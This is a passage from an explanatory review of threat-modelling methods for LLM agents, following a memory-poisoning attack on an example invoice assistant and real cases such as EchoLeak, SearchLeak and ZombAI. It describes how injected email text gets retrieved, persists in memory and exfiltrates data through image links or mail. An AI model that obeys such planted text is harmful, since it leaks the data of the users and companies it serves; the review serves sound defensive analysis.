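| The model forwards one invoice in the same session | Low | 1.62 | 2.51 | 4.2 |
| A stored note forwards every later invoice | High | 1.62 | 4.22 | 5.9 |

The score rises because more invoices leak. None of the eight parameters measures how long an effect lasts, so the second score stays at 5.9 whether the company finds the note after a day or a year.

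Moia and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. An insider threat gets the same score on a company's own servers as on a cloud provider's, although more people have access in the cloud. They also rated the threats from their literature review using OWASP's risk rating, and six were critical, compared with none under CVSS. They treat the scores as reference points, not exact measurements. A team can use the scores to compare designs, but it should record a poisoned note's expected lifetime separately.

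### Tampering split in two

Zhang and colleagues used STRIDE to decide what to look for when auditing OpenClaw's source code. They drew a data flow diagram with three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core passes work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts the network. At each boundary, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition.

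They left out repudiation, which they considered a matter of audit logs, and most denial of service, which shows up only when a program runs. They divided tampering in two because untrusted text can enter a prompt or memory, and an untrusted value can reach a command or file operation. The check for one does not help with the other. For example, removing control characters from text before it enters a prompt does not catch a dangerous file path that the model generates afterwards.

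| Category | STRIDE threat | What crosses the boundary | Component responsible | Semgrep rules | CodeQL rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Tampering | Text on its way into a prompt or memory | Prompt builder, memory writer | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Tampering | Values from the model or user | Tool dispatcher, skill loader | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | Elevation of privilege | File paths, sandbox settings | File adapter, sandbox manager | 14 | 12 |
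| Network and communication | Information disclosure | Web addresses, log entries, error messages | Network client, logger | 13 | 7 |
| Authentication and authorisation | Spoofing | The caller's identity | Permission gate | 9 | 4 |

The forwarding attack crosses both tampering boundaries, first when the supplier's sentence enters memory and again when the model passes the outside address to the mail tool. The split therefore gives the invoice assistant's team two places to check, where the single word gave one. The split could go further, because prompt handling still groups the memory writer with the prompt builder, even though only the memory writer is certain to receive the information that a sentence came from an email.

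To search for these weaknesses, Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. They derived the rules from 229 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities and tested them on 217 later ones that they had not seen while writing the rules. Adding the new rules to the standard ones raised Semgrep's detection rate on the later vulnerabilities from 21.7% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. A vulnerability counted as detected if the scanner raised an alarm anywhere in a file that the eventual fix changed, so some alarms may have pointed to a different fault.

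Each scanner produced over 3,400 alarms on OpenClaw's current code, which has more than 16,000 files. A reviewer inspected 25 alarms from each scanner, and only 3 in each sample matched the weakness that the rule described, a precision of 12%. The six correct alarms concerned file paths, web addresses, error messages, sandboxing and authorisation, and none concerned prompts or memory.

One of the prompt-handling rules addresses a flaw in OpenClaw, which had inserted the name of the user's working folder into the system prompt. A folder name can contain line breaks or invisible characters that break up the prompt's structure, so the rule flags code that inserts such a name without calling a cleaning function. A similar rule for the invoice assistant could flag that the memory writer saves email text without calling any check, but it could not measure how well a check worked. Because the audit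 drops repudiation, none of its categories covers whether the note records its source.

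## Following an attack across components and sessions

STRIDE-per-element put the forwarding attack into four separate cells, with nothing to show that one leads to the next. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) makes this its main objection to reviewing an AI application one component at a time. Schneider, a security architect, imagines a review of an office assistant that reads email, searches documents and calls tools. Mailbox access requires a login, the search filters its results, only authorised people can reach the model and its system prompt, and every tool is on an approved list. The reviewer passes all four components, but an outsider's email can lead the assistant to collect confidential data and send it out.

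Schneider's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the public vulnerability catalogue lists as CVE-2025-32711.

### EchoLeak

Copilot answers an employee's questions using the mail, files and chats the employee can open. Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers that May and disclosed it in June. There was no sign that anyone had used it against a customer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

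Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker could email an employee but could not log in or ask Copilot anything. They and the people who discovered the attack call it "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The employee did have to ask Copilot something, as people do in ordinary work.

| Step | What the component was allowed to do | Existing check | Why the check failed | Possible cut |
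|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | Accept mail from outside | A classifier for planted instructions | The email seemed to address its human reader | A better classifier |
| Retrieval | Search outside mail along with internal files | The employee's access rights | The employee was entitled to read both | Keep outside mail away from internal files |
| Answer | Include links and images | A filter for outside links | The filter missed one way of writing them | Remove every outside address |
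| Display | Load images automatically | A list of approved domains | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address | Load no image whose address the model wrote |

The image's address contained the stolen data, so requesting the image sent the data to the attacker's server. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), an account by the researchers who found the vulnerability, also explains how they got Copilot to retrieve the email. They wrote one long email with sections on many office topics, so that some passage would match whatever the employee asked. They also included an instruction telling the reader not to mention the email, which kept Copilot from naming it as a source.

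Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the main chain, two of which were faults in single components. A careful reviewer could have found the gap in the link filter, or the approved service that fetched any address, without knowing about the rest of the chain. Schneider is therefore only partly right to state, in the talk slides *Every Component Passed Review*, that what went wrong "wasn't a bug".

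The objection is much stronger for retrieval. The employee was entitled to read the email and the files, so the access check correctly allowed both. The harm came from putting them in one context window, where an outsider's text could control what happened to internal data. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to an unprivileged program using a privileged one, which is the confused deputy problem again.

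Fixing the faulty filters blocks one route for stealing data but leaves the outsider's text alongside that data. *SearchLeak* (Taler, June 2026) described another attack chain in Copilot that could steal emails and security codes after a single click. The Next Web groups it with EchoLeak and a third Copilot attack, Reprompt, as examples of prompt injection making old kinds of web flaw dangerous again. SearchLeak started from a link, so keeping outside email away from internal files would not have stopped it. A team therefore needs controls where the attacker's text enters and a control near where data leaves that works however the text got in.

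The invoice assistant cannot ignore outside mail because its job is to read it. But EchoLeak does show that the assistant's diagram is missing a flow. If the clerk's screen loads images automatically, an answer can send data to the internet without using the mail tool, and a check on email recipients would not catch this.

### Applying STRIDE to the path

Schneider also replies to the objection, arguing that an attack that looks compliant when the analyst applies STRIDE to each component no longer does when the analyst applies it to the attack path. Treated as one flow, EchoLeak sends internal data to an outsider's server, which is plainly information disclosure. The six categories can describe the harm, but analysts can miss it when they examine the elements separately.

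A more modest change is STRIDE-per-interaction, in which the analyst considers each data flow together with its sender and receiver. This helps when the sender and receiver have visibly different levels of trust, but it still covers only one step at a time. The forwarding attack passes through eight flows between the supplier and the outside address, and in six of them both the sender and receiver are part of the company's own application.

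Applying STRIDE to the whole path solves this, but the team has to identify the paths itself. Memory also puts a loop in the diagram, so the number of possible paths is unlimited. The team can keep the work manageable by listing where outside text enters and what harm it could do. In the invoice assistant, outside text enters through emails or documents and can cause a harmful outgoing message or a false answer to the clerk. Each combination can happen within one session or, through memory, in a later one. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, which the team can examine by hand.

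The reply is therefore a sound defence of STRIDE's categories, but the analyst has to add the path tracing. Schneider recommends path tracing from experience with security reviews and doesn't report a comparison of what teams find with and without it. The pass verdicts for the four components were also reconstructed after EchoLeak was public, and a stricter reviewer might have failed one of them.

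### Showing time in the diagram

An ordinary data flow diagram doesn't show when anything happens. The arrow into long-term memory may stand for a write in March and the arrow out for a search in June. Schneider's slides add an arrow from memory back to the agent's planning, labelled "Poisons future sessions". The arrow is a useful reminder, but it doesn't show who is still present in the later session or which checks have already happened.

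A clearer method is to draw the application once per session and make the output of one drawing the input of the next. In the notation used earlier, M(1) is the state of memory after session 1:

- Session 1: supplier → tool runner → transcript → memory writer → M(1)
- Session 2: M(1) → prompt builder → model → tool runner → outside address

The supplier appears as a source only in session 1, so the team should draw a trust boundary where M(1) enters session 2. A third copy of the application would show whether the attack spreads to new notes.

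The team should place every store that outlives a session between the drawings, and write down what would remove the attacker's text from it.

| Store | What carries over | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The original email | Deleting the email |
| Document index | Passages from a filed attachment | Withdrawing the document and updating the index |
| Transcript | The fetched email, if the clerk can reopen the conversation | Deleting the conversation |
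| Long-term memory | A note based on the email | Deleting the note and any later notes based on it |

The original diagram did not include the mailbox among the assistant's data stores. EchoLeak is a reason to add it, since a malicious email can remain there until a search finds it. Deleting the email clears only the first row of the table.

### An attack tree over two sessions

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, called the root, and breaks it down into the conditions that would achieve it. The attacker must meet every condition below an AND node, but only one below an OR node. Some trees also use a sequential AND, where the attacker must meet every condition in a fixed order.

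The root for the forwarding attack is "an invoice reaches the outside address", a sequential AND with five parts. "Later" marks the nodes that happen after session 1 ends.

1. Delivery (OR)
   - The tool runner fetches the supplier's email.
   - A search returns an attachment with the same sentence.
2. Write (OR)
   - The memory writer takes the false preference from the outside text.
   - The model repeats it in an answer, and the memory writer takes it from there.
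3. Survival, later (AND)
   - Nobody finds the note and deletes it.
   - The memory system does not drop or overwrite it.
4. Retrieval, later (OR)
   - A search selects the note for a request about invoices.
   - The application loads the note without searching for it.
5. Action, later (AND)
   - The model puts the outside address in a mail request.
   - The tool runner sends the mail without checking the recipient.

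After sending the email, the supplier only waits for invoices. Blocking the supplier's address or deleting the email no longer helps during the later nodes. Survival is easy to overlook because it requires no action from any component.

Schneider's slides include attack trees with persistence as an optional branch. That works for a goal the attacker can reach in one session, such as a false answer to the next question. When the harm happens in a later session, the attacker's content must survive until then and be retrieved, so both steps belong under the AND node.

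A defender can block an AND node by preventing any one of its conditions, but has to prevent all of them to block an OR node. Checking the recipient is therefore enough to stop this attack, but filtering incoming emails isn't, because the attachment is another route. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) calls a group of controls that closes every route a cut set. A cut set is minimal if removing any one control would reopen a route.

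A second tree shows whether a control stops more than one attack. If the supplier instead wants the clerk to pay into a false account, the first four parts stay almost the same and only the action changes. The recipient check stops only the first attack, but a memory writer that accepts neither preferences nor account details from outside text would stop both.

### From trees to risk scores

Nagaraja and Bahsi built attack trees for their healthcare assistant around three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and disrupting access. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment*, they publish detailed scores for the first goal, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Likelihood depends on how much technical skill and knowledge of medical procedures an attack requires. They score each harm by its easiest attack path. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores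 20, with 4 for likelihood because direct prompt injection is easy, and 5 for impact. Mixing up patients' information scores 9, with 3 for both likelihood and impact.

They acknowledge that the score would change if the hospital made prompt injection harder, since another path might then become the easiest. They leave validation by medical and security experts to future work. They classify memory poisoning as an orchestration error and give such errors a likelihood of 2 to 3, partly because the attacker often needs internal access. A supplier who can poison the invoice assistant's memory by email doesn't need that access, so copying that likelihood would understate the risk.

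Their other 2026 study uses attack-defence trees, which attach controls to the steps they make harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, take the score for each step from a published vulnerability that resembles it. They use the part of CVSS that measures ease of attack:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

The factors stand for how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must do something. A higher E means an easier attack. An OR node takes the highest E among its children, because the attacker can choose the easiest option. An AND node takes the lowest, because the attacker must meet every condition, including the hardest. Impact enters the calculation only at the root.

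In one of their examples, an attacker can prepare in two ways, with E values of 2.8 and 1.6, and must then complete a step with an E of 2.1. The preparation gets max(2.8, 1.6) = 2.8 and the path gets min(2.8, 2.1) = 2.1. Adding an impact of 3.6 gives a total of 5.7.

Adding impact once makes sense because several goals can share the same early steps. Taking the minimum E is less suitable for a long path, because five steps with an E of 2.1 get the same score as one. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 33%.

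The method can also make a defence look better than it is, because it treats a step as complex when at least half of the ways to prepare for it are complex. If there are two easy ways to prepare and a control makes one of them complex, E for the next step falls from 2.8 to 1.6 under the CVSS weights, even though the attacker can still use the other easy way. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe counting ties as complex as "conservative", but it lowers the estimated risk.

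They also leave E unchanged when a hospital adds logging or alerts, because these don't make a single exploit harder. That is reasonable for an attack that finishes immediately. But in the forwarding attack, an alert prevents the harm if it leads someone to delete the note before session 2, so the team should count it as a control on the survival node.

The published scores that the method borrows are uncertain too. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 because the user had to do something, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because it considered user action unnecessary. The people who found the flaw called it critical. Scorers could disagree about memory poisoning for the same reason, since the attack requires the clerk to make a later request, but the clerk would have made that request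 anyway.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that the same model's write rate can change greatly with the software around it, so a likelihood for the write step is even harder to borrow. Schneider's slides suggest giving each control a bypass rate. Their examples, which have no source, are a classifier that blocks about 85% of attacks and another guardrail that blocks about 70%. If the two fail independently, 4.5% of attacks (0.15 × 0.30) get past both, but if every attack that evades the classifier also evades the guardrail, 15% do. Attackers also adapt, and one who words an email like ordinary business is trying to make both controls miss the same attack.

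The team should therefore record each likelihood as a range. If the same control is best at both ends of the range, the exact figure matters little. If not, the team needs to test its own application before choosing a control.

### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain describes an attack as a series of stages, so that defenders can look for a way to stop it at each one. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to "promptware", their name for prompts that work like malicious software.

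| Stage | Meaning | In the forwarding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | The tool runner fetches the email |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's safety training or the developer's rules | Unnecessary if forwarding looks permitted |
| Reconnaissance | The text gets the model to find out what data and tools it has | Unnecessary, as the supplier can guess |
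| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | The false note |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions | Possible through further emails |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users or applications | Possible if another assistant reads the outgoing mail |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Invoices go to the outside address |

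Brodt and colleagues point out that attackers can skip or combine stages. The forwarding attack may need only three of the seven, so the number of stages an attack uses is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

Their evidence is a review of 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025–2026. That makes 22 cases that reached four stages, although the abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15. No case went beyond five stages. Many were demonstrations by researchers, and the review covers prominent cases rather than a representative sample. The review shows that attacks on real products can have several stages, but not how often criminals carry them out.

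The support also varies by stage. In the review's main table, 17 cases show persistence, two show command and control and one shows reconnaissance. In nine of the 17, the attacker's text stayed in a source such as a mailbox or document until the application retrieved it, which Brodt and colleagues call retrieval-dependent persistence. EchoLeak counts as one of these even though it changed nothing in long-term memory. Six cases had retrieval-independent persistence, where poisoned memory is guaranteed to enter every later interaction.

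That guarantee holds only if the application loads all its memories every time, which the invoice assistant doesn't. A team should classify persistence by how the text gets back into the context window, regardless of where it is stored.

Making persistence a separate stage still prompts the team to ask what remains after the first session and how to remove it, which STRIDE does not. Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that initial access will happen and to concentrate on the later stages. Their defences against persistence include asking the user to confirm writes to memory and resetting the application's stored state. Confirmation adds a delay and depends on the user noticing a false note. Resetting is more thorough, but it would also remove the preferences that make the invoice assistant useful.

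Persistence can also let the attacker send new instructions later. In a 2024 demonstration called ZombAI, instructions stored in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly check GitHub for new commands. In the invoice assistant, a note telling it to follow a supplier's latest instructions would have a similar effect. The supplier could then influence the nodes marked "later" in the attack tree, so blocking the supplier's address would help in this case.

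Lateral movement can make an attack larger than it looks from any one component. In Matsuoka's example with two classes of agent, a compromised agent compromises, on average, fewer than one other agent of its own class, so neither class could sustain the spread alone. But each class also infects the other, which brings the overall growth factor to 1.092 per round, and the attack initially spreads. Isolating the agents from outside contact and limiting persistence reduces the factor to 0.381, and the attack dies out. Matsuoka chose the inputs for illustration, so the results don't estimate how fast a real attack would spread.

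As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public case of the full scenario behind this example, in which a dormant instruction spreads among many agents and later triggers destruction. Researchers have demonstrated its parts separately, but Matsuoka warns that those results don't prove the whole scenario works.

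## Extended methods and how well they find these threats

Tracing an attack path through the invoice assistant works only if the team already suspects that a supplier's text can reach long-term memory. Since 2025, security researchers and industry groups have published extended methods meant to prompt that suspicion earlier. Some add a category of threat, some have the analyst divide the system into layers before looking for threats, and others supply a catalogue of known attacks to check the design against.

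A good test of such a method is whether it leads the analyst to ask whose text can influence what the memory writer stores. If it only supplies the name "memory poisoning", the team can label the forwarding attack after someone notices it, but may still choose an ineffective remedy, such as signing the notes.

### Adding categories

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, context and memory poisoning, subverted reasoning and unsafe use of tools.

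The new letter, A, would bring together what STRIDE spreads over four cells, because it covers both context poisoning (the false note) and unsafe tool use (the later email to the outside address). But A specifies only that the target is an AI agent, whereas each of the other six categories points to a property to protect, and so to a control. An analyst looking for "agent-specific attacks" on the memory writer therefore has to know already what they look like.

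Bandara and colleagues use software to supply that knowledge. Three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, analyse the diagram and list possible threats. A reasoning model then merges their lists into one. The researchers trained the vision-language models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams labelled with threats and remedies.

Their evaluation gives little evidence of how many threats the software finds. They set aside about 200 records, a sixth of the total, for testing, but don't report what share of the threats in them the models identified. In their training curves, the error on held-out diagrams was up to three times the error on the training diagrams, which they acknowledge is a sign of overfitting.

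The other evidence consists of examples. Before training, one model found only a prompt injection in a diagram, and afterwards it also reported context poisoning and unsafe tool use. Another learned to report memory poisoning and recommended hashing the agent's memory and tracking where its contents came from. Hashing has the same weakness as signing, but the supplier's false note could be exposed by tracking its origin. The examples show that the models learned the new labels, but without a comparison with human analysts or ordinary STRIDE, they don't support the paper's claim that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification".

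Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, are more specific. Their scheme, ATFAA (Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents), divides nine threats into five groups and assigns each threat a STRIDE category.

| Group | Threat | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hijacked reasoning | Tampering |
| Reasoning | Corrupted or drifting goals | Tampering |
| Persistence | Memory poisoning and belief loops | Tampering, information disclosure |
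| Execution | Unauthorised actions | Elevation of privilege |
| Execution | Exhausted computing resources | Denial of service |
| Trust | Spoofed identities | Spoofing |
| Trust | Manipulation of people who trust the agent | Spoofing |
| Governance | Reviewers flooded with alerts | Denial of service |
| Governance | Evasion and hidden responsibility | Repudiation |

With the persistence group, the analyst has to think about time, especially in the entry on belief loops. In a belief loop, the agent draws a conclusion from a false memory, stores the conclusion and later retrieves it as evidence. For example, after the invoice assistant has forwarded one invoice, the memory writer might note that this customer's invoices go to the outside address. That note then appears to be independent support for the false preference. MemoryDojo's propagation measurements show that poison spreads to later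 entries in this way.

The defences, a set of six strategies called SHIELD, are less helpful. For memory poisoning, Narajala and Narayan recommend hashes and message authentication codes. An analyst using ATFAA is therefore directed to the right data store but given the same unsuitable remedy. A panel of seven researchers and practitioners reviewed a draft of the scheme. Narajala and Narayan describe the work as mainly theoretical and don't report whether analysts find more threats with it.

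### Dividing the system into layers

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance. The analyst sorts the system's parts into seven layers, checks each layer against a list of threats, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. Risk assessment, mitigation and monitoring follow. The table shows one reasonable way to place the invoice assistant's parts.

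| Layer | Parts of the invoice assistant | Closest listed threat to the forwarding attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The clerk, the suppliers, the mail tool | Agent tool misuse |
| 6. Security and compliance (cuts across the others) | Access rules, the recipient check | None |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and monitors | Evasion of detection |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The company's server | None |
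| 3. Agent frameworks | Prompt builder, memory writer, tool runner | Input validation attacks |
| 2. Data operations | Transcript, document index, long-term memory | Data tampering |
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Adversarial examples |

Huang lists 50 threats under the seven layers but does not mention an agent's memory in any of them. In layer 2, Huang defines data poisoning as manipulating training data, which the supplier never alters. Data tampering means modifying data in transit or at rest, so the analyst again has to decide whether a permitted write counts. Huang also lists compromised retrieval pipelines, so the list covers the document index more directly than long-term memory.

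The search for attacks that cross layers is more useful. In the placement above, every note passes from layer 3 to layer 2 when the memory writer stores it, and back when the prompt builder reads it. The analyst therefore has a reason to examine both flows, which they would have skipped under the rule of ignoring flows within a zone. However, in Huang's main example an attacker breaks into a container, then corrupts a data store and through it the next version of the model. An analyst who follows this example and looks for break-ins could still judge the memory writer safe, because nobody has broken into it.

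Analysts also disagree about where memory belongs. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), an article by the security company Bishop Fox, applies MAESTRO to an invented agent that books business travel. It puts memory poisoning in layer 2 and describes a case similar to the forwarding attack, where text planted in a vendor's file leads the agent to treat that vendor as one the company prefers. It suggests validating all outside data and making memory read-only for critical settings. Read-only memory would work for the company's own policies, but not for the clerk's preferences, which the invoice assistant has to be able to update.

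In *Securing Agentic AI* (a separate work from Narajala and Narayan's, which has the same main title), Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) apply MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network. One of their tables gives layer 1 as the primary layer for memory manipulation, and another gives layer 3. The difference matters when a team assigns layers to different people or chooses controls layer by layer.

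Zambare and colleagues score each threat by multiplying likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation, each on a scale of 1 to 3:

R = P × I × E.

They score poisoning the agent's knowledge base at 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, where the 1 means they rate it hard to exploit. They then test the threat by adding 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. The agent responds by capturing network traffic for much longer, which produces huge files and slows its detection of real attacks. They conclude that the attack took little effort. With a 3 for ease of exploitation, its score would be 27, equal to the highest in their table.

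They present the experiment as evidence for MAESTRO, but it shows only that the agent trusted its history file. They edited the file by hand, which the supplier could not do with the invoice assistant's memory. They also didn't test whether an analyst using another method would have missed the problem.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough application. It analyses the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's scheme for letting AI agents buy things for a user. The paper identifies 48 threats, rates eight of them high-risk in at least one arrangement of the system, and demonstrates attacks covering all eight. It concludes that a valid signature on a payment doesn't show that the purchase reflects the user's wishes, because someone may have manipulated the agent's context beforehand. Signatures in a conversation history have the same limit.

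But before listing threats, Aviv and colleagues divided each transaction into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records afterwards. They needed these phases because a user can authorise a purchase and leave before the agent has chosen the goods. MAESTRO's seven layers don't provide them. A team using MAESTRO on the invoice assistant would likewise have to add the separate sessions itself.

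### Checking against a catalogue

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main risks for AI agents. Entry ASI06 is memory and context poisoning. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, its effects can reach other sessions or agents, and the entry covers retrieval stores, memory and context windows. The invoice assistant has all three of these components.

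The entry's name would help mostly with labelling, but one of its co-leads describes the underlying concern well in the OWASP article on MemoryTrap, as an agent that "does not just process untrusted input, but carries it forward". Even a team that had never heard of memory poisoning would find the memory writer if it looked for every place where the invoice assistant carries outside text forward. It would also find the transcript and compaction.

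OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer guide, lists 17 threats and provides questions about the system to help teams choose among them. One question is "Does the AI agent rely on stored memory for decision-making?" The invoice assistant does, so the team considers memory poisoning and cascading hallucinations, in which false output from the model enters memory and supports further errors. The question works well because a team can answer it from the design, before anyone has thought of an attack.

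The guide is less helpful on how malicious content gets into memory. Its entry on memory poisoning covers direct prompt injection, where memory is isolated, and shared memory, through which one user can affect others. The supplier uses neither route. The entry on goal manipulation does include instructions hidden in a tool's output, so a careful reader could work out the supplier's attack by combining the two entries. Someone who read only the memory entry might conclude that an assistant was safe if its only user was a trusted clerk.

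OWASP's remedies for memory poisoning also vary in how much they would help the invoice assistant. Validating content before storage might stop the supplier's note, but authenticating memory access would not. OWASP recommends taking snapshots of memory as well. Restoring a snapshot from before the note was stored would remove the note, along with any genuine preferences the clerk had added since the snapshot.

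MITRE ATLAS, the source of much of Nagaraja and Bahsi's threat list, catalogues what attackers do. Its entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* has sub-entries for memory and the conversation thread. The entry includes getting a model to add instructions or preferences to memory, which closely fits the forwarding attack. Another entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, covers instructions or false statements planted where an agent's tool will retrieve them, which fits the supplier's email.

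The analyst needs both entries to cover the forwarding attack and has to see that one leads to the other. The team should also record which version of the catalogue it used. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the agent entries, lists context poisoning and memory among 14 techniques and sub-techniques added in one update. An analysis based on an older copy would lack them. MITRE also includes the two entries in D3FEND, its database of defences, but has not yet linked either to the parts of a system it affects, so the analyst has to find suitable defences elsewhere.

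OWASP's questions are the most useful catalogue material for a team that doesn't yet suspect anything. ATLAS is more useful once the team has found the component that writes to memory and wants to know what an attacker could do with it.

### Whether STRIDE is inadequate for agents

Huang argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover threats such as data poisoning and has difficulty with agents that act on their own or interact with each other. Zambare and colleagues object that it treats a system's architecture as static. OWASP takes the milder position that teams must expand established methods or map them to AI vulnerabilities.

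Others keep STRIDE's six categories. Moia and colleagues, for example, reworded them and paired them with matching OWASP entries where any existed. Bishop Fox writes that AI "doesn't break STRIDE" but does break "the idea that systems have fixed roles", since an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. However, in the same article it writes that STRIDE "breaks down for agentic AI" and recommends using it together with MAESTRO.

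The forwarding attack supports the idea that one element can have several roles. Suppose the team draws long-term memory as a data store in the session where the memory writer adds the note, and as an external entity in the later session, where it supplies text the model may act on. The per-element table then adds spoofing and repudiation to the later drawing without needing a new category. It left out these two threats when memory was only a data store.

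ATFAA also supports this side of the argument, perhaps unintentionally. Narajala and Narayan argue that agents need "a new lens for security", yet they found a STRIDE category for all nine of their threats. But STRIDE has no step in which the analyst gives memory a second role, so critics are right that an analyst following the ordinary procedure could miss the attack, even though the categories can describe it. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point and would either add categories or adapt the existing ones.

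The argument about roles can go wrong in Bishop Fox's simplest example, where the travel agent only passes requests between an employee and an internal database of approved vendors and travel profiles. Bishop Fox considers STRIDE sufficient because replacing the agent with an ordinary program wouldn't materially change the threats. But if employees can type free text into their profiles, a model might follow an instruction in that text, while an ordinary program would treat it as data. The analyst therefore has to ask who wrote the stored text, even when every component seems to have one familiar role.

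### Three methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of methods. In June 2025 they searched for threat-modelling methods suited to AI systems, found 337 candidate papers and narrowed them to eight. From these they chose three methods, which did not include ASTRIDE, ATFAA or MAESTRO:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework has lists of STRIDE threats for data, models, processes and their environment.
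- ADMIn concentrates on attacks against datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool. The analyst adds AI assets such as prompts to the diagram, and the tool draws on ATLAS and other catalogues to suggest threats.

They applied all three to the system that processes customers' emails and writes market reports. Its description includes three model-assisted processes, but the results cover four. They then checked the threats against OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which is separate from its list for agents.

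| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
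| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |

All three methods missed five of the nine applicable categories. For the invoice assistant, the most serious of these gaps is excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its task requires. For example, the forwarding attack depends on a mail tool that accepts any recipient. The methods also could not represent supply-chain risks, such as those from a third party's model or software library.

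The company's system had no retrieval index, so the comparison doesn't show whether the methods would find poisoned documents. It is even less informative about long-term memory, because the OWASP list used to assess the methods has no separate entry for memory. According to OWASP's agentic guide, memory poisoning goes beyond the static data poisoning on that list. A method could therefore have covered every category on the list and still missed the forwarding attack.

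The scoring is also coarse. A method got credit for a category if it raised a relevant threat anywhere in the system, so the table doesn't show how many individual threats each method missed or how many of its warnings were wrong. The researchers matched threats to categories themselves and left out unclear matches. They did not apply ordinary STRIDE for comparison, so the results can't show how much the extensions improved on it.

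Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods, which none of them had used, after reading a report on the results that included the coverage figures. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven measures, including effort and the ability to find AI-specific threats. Because the raters had relied on the report, their ratings are not independent evidence that ThreatFinderAI finds more threats. Their comments are still a useful guide to what would make a small company adopt such a method. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", and others asked for checklists, short training sessions and a connection to the team's ticketing system.

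### Earlier research and the missing test

A 2015 study by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, cited by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, found that STRIDE takes a relatively long time and that analysts tend to overlook threats even when they use it on conventional software. A team using STRIDE may therefore miss memory poisoning because threat modelling is difficult in general, not because STRIDE has a gap specific to AI. Only a comparison between methods could show which explanation is right.

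They also cite 2025 research by Mbaka and colleagues, which found that written descriptions of a system and its threats were sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams for checking whether a STRIDE analysis is complete. This suggests that a reviewer of the invoice assistant would benefit from a few sentences alongside the diagram on what the memory writer reads and when its notes are retrieved. The finding concerns reviewing a finished analysis, so it doesn't show that teams should stop drawing diagrams.

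No published study appears to have run a controlled test of any threat-modelling method on an application with long-term memory. Aviv and colleagues compared their MAESTRO catalogue with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that generates threat models with a language model. Comparing two lists can reveal omissions, but it doesn't measure what a team of analysts would find. Yang and colleagues tested memory systems under attack, and they propose future work on defences and repeated poisoning, not on methods of analysis.

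Their benchmark could nevertheless supply what such a test needs most, a system whose weaknesses researchers have already measured. Researchers could give the same description of it to several teams at random, with some using ordinary STRIDE and others an extended method. Two standard measures would then apply:

recall = real threats found / all real threats,

precision = real threats found / all threats reported.

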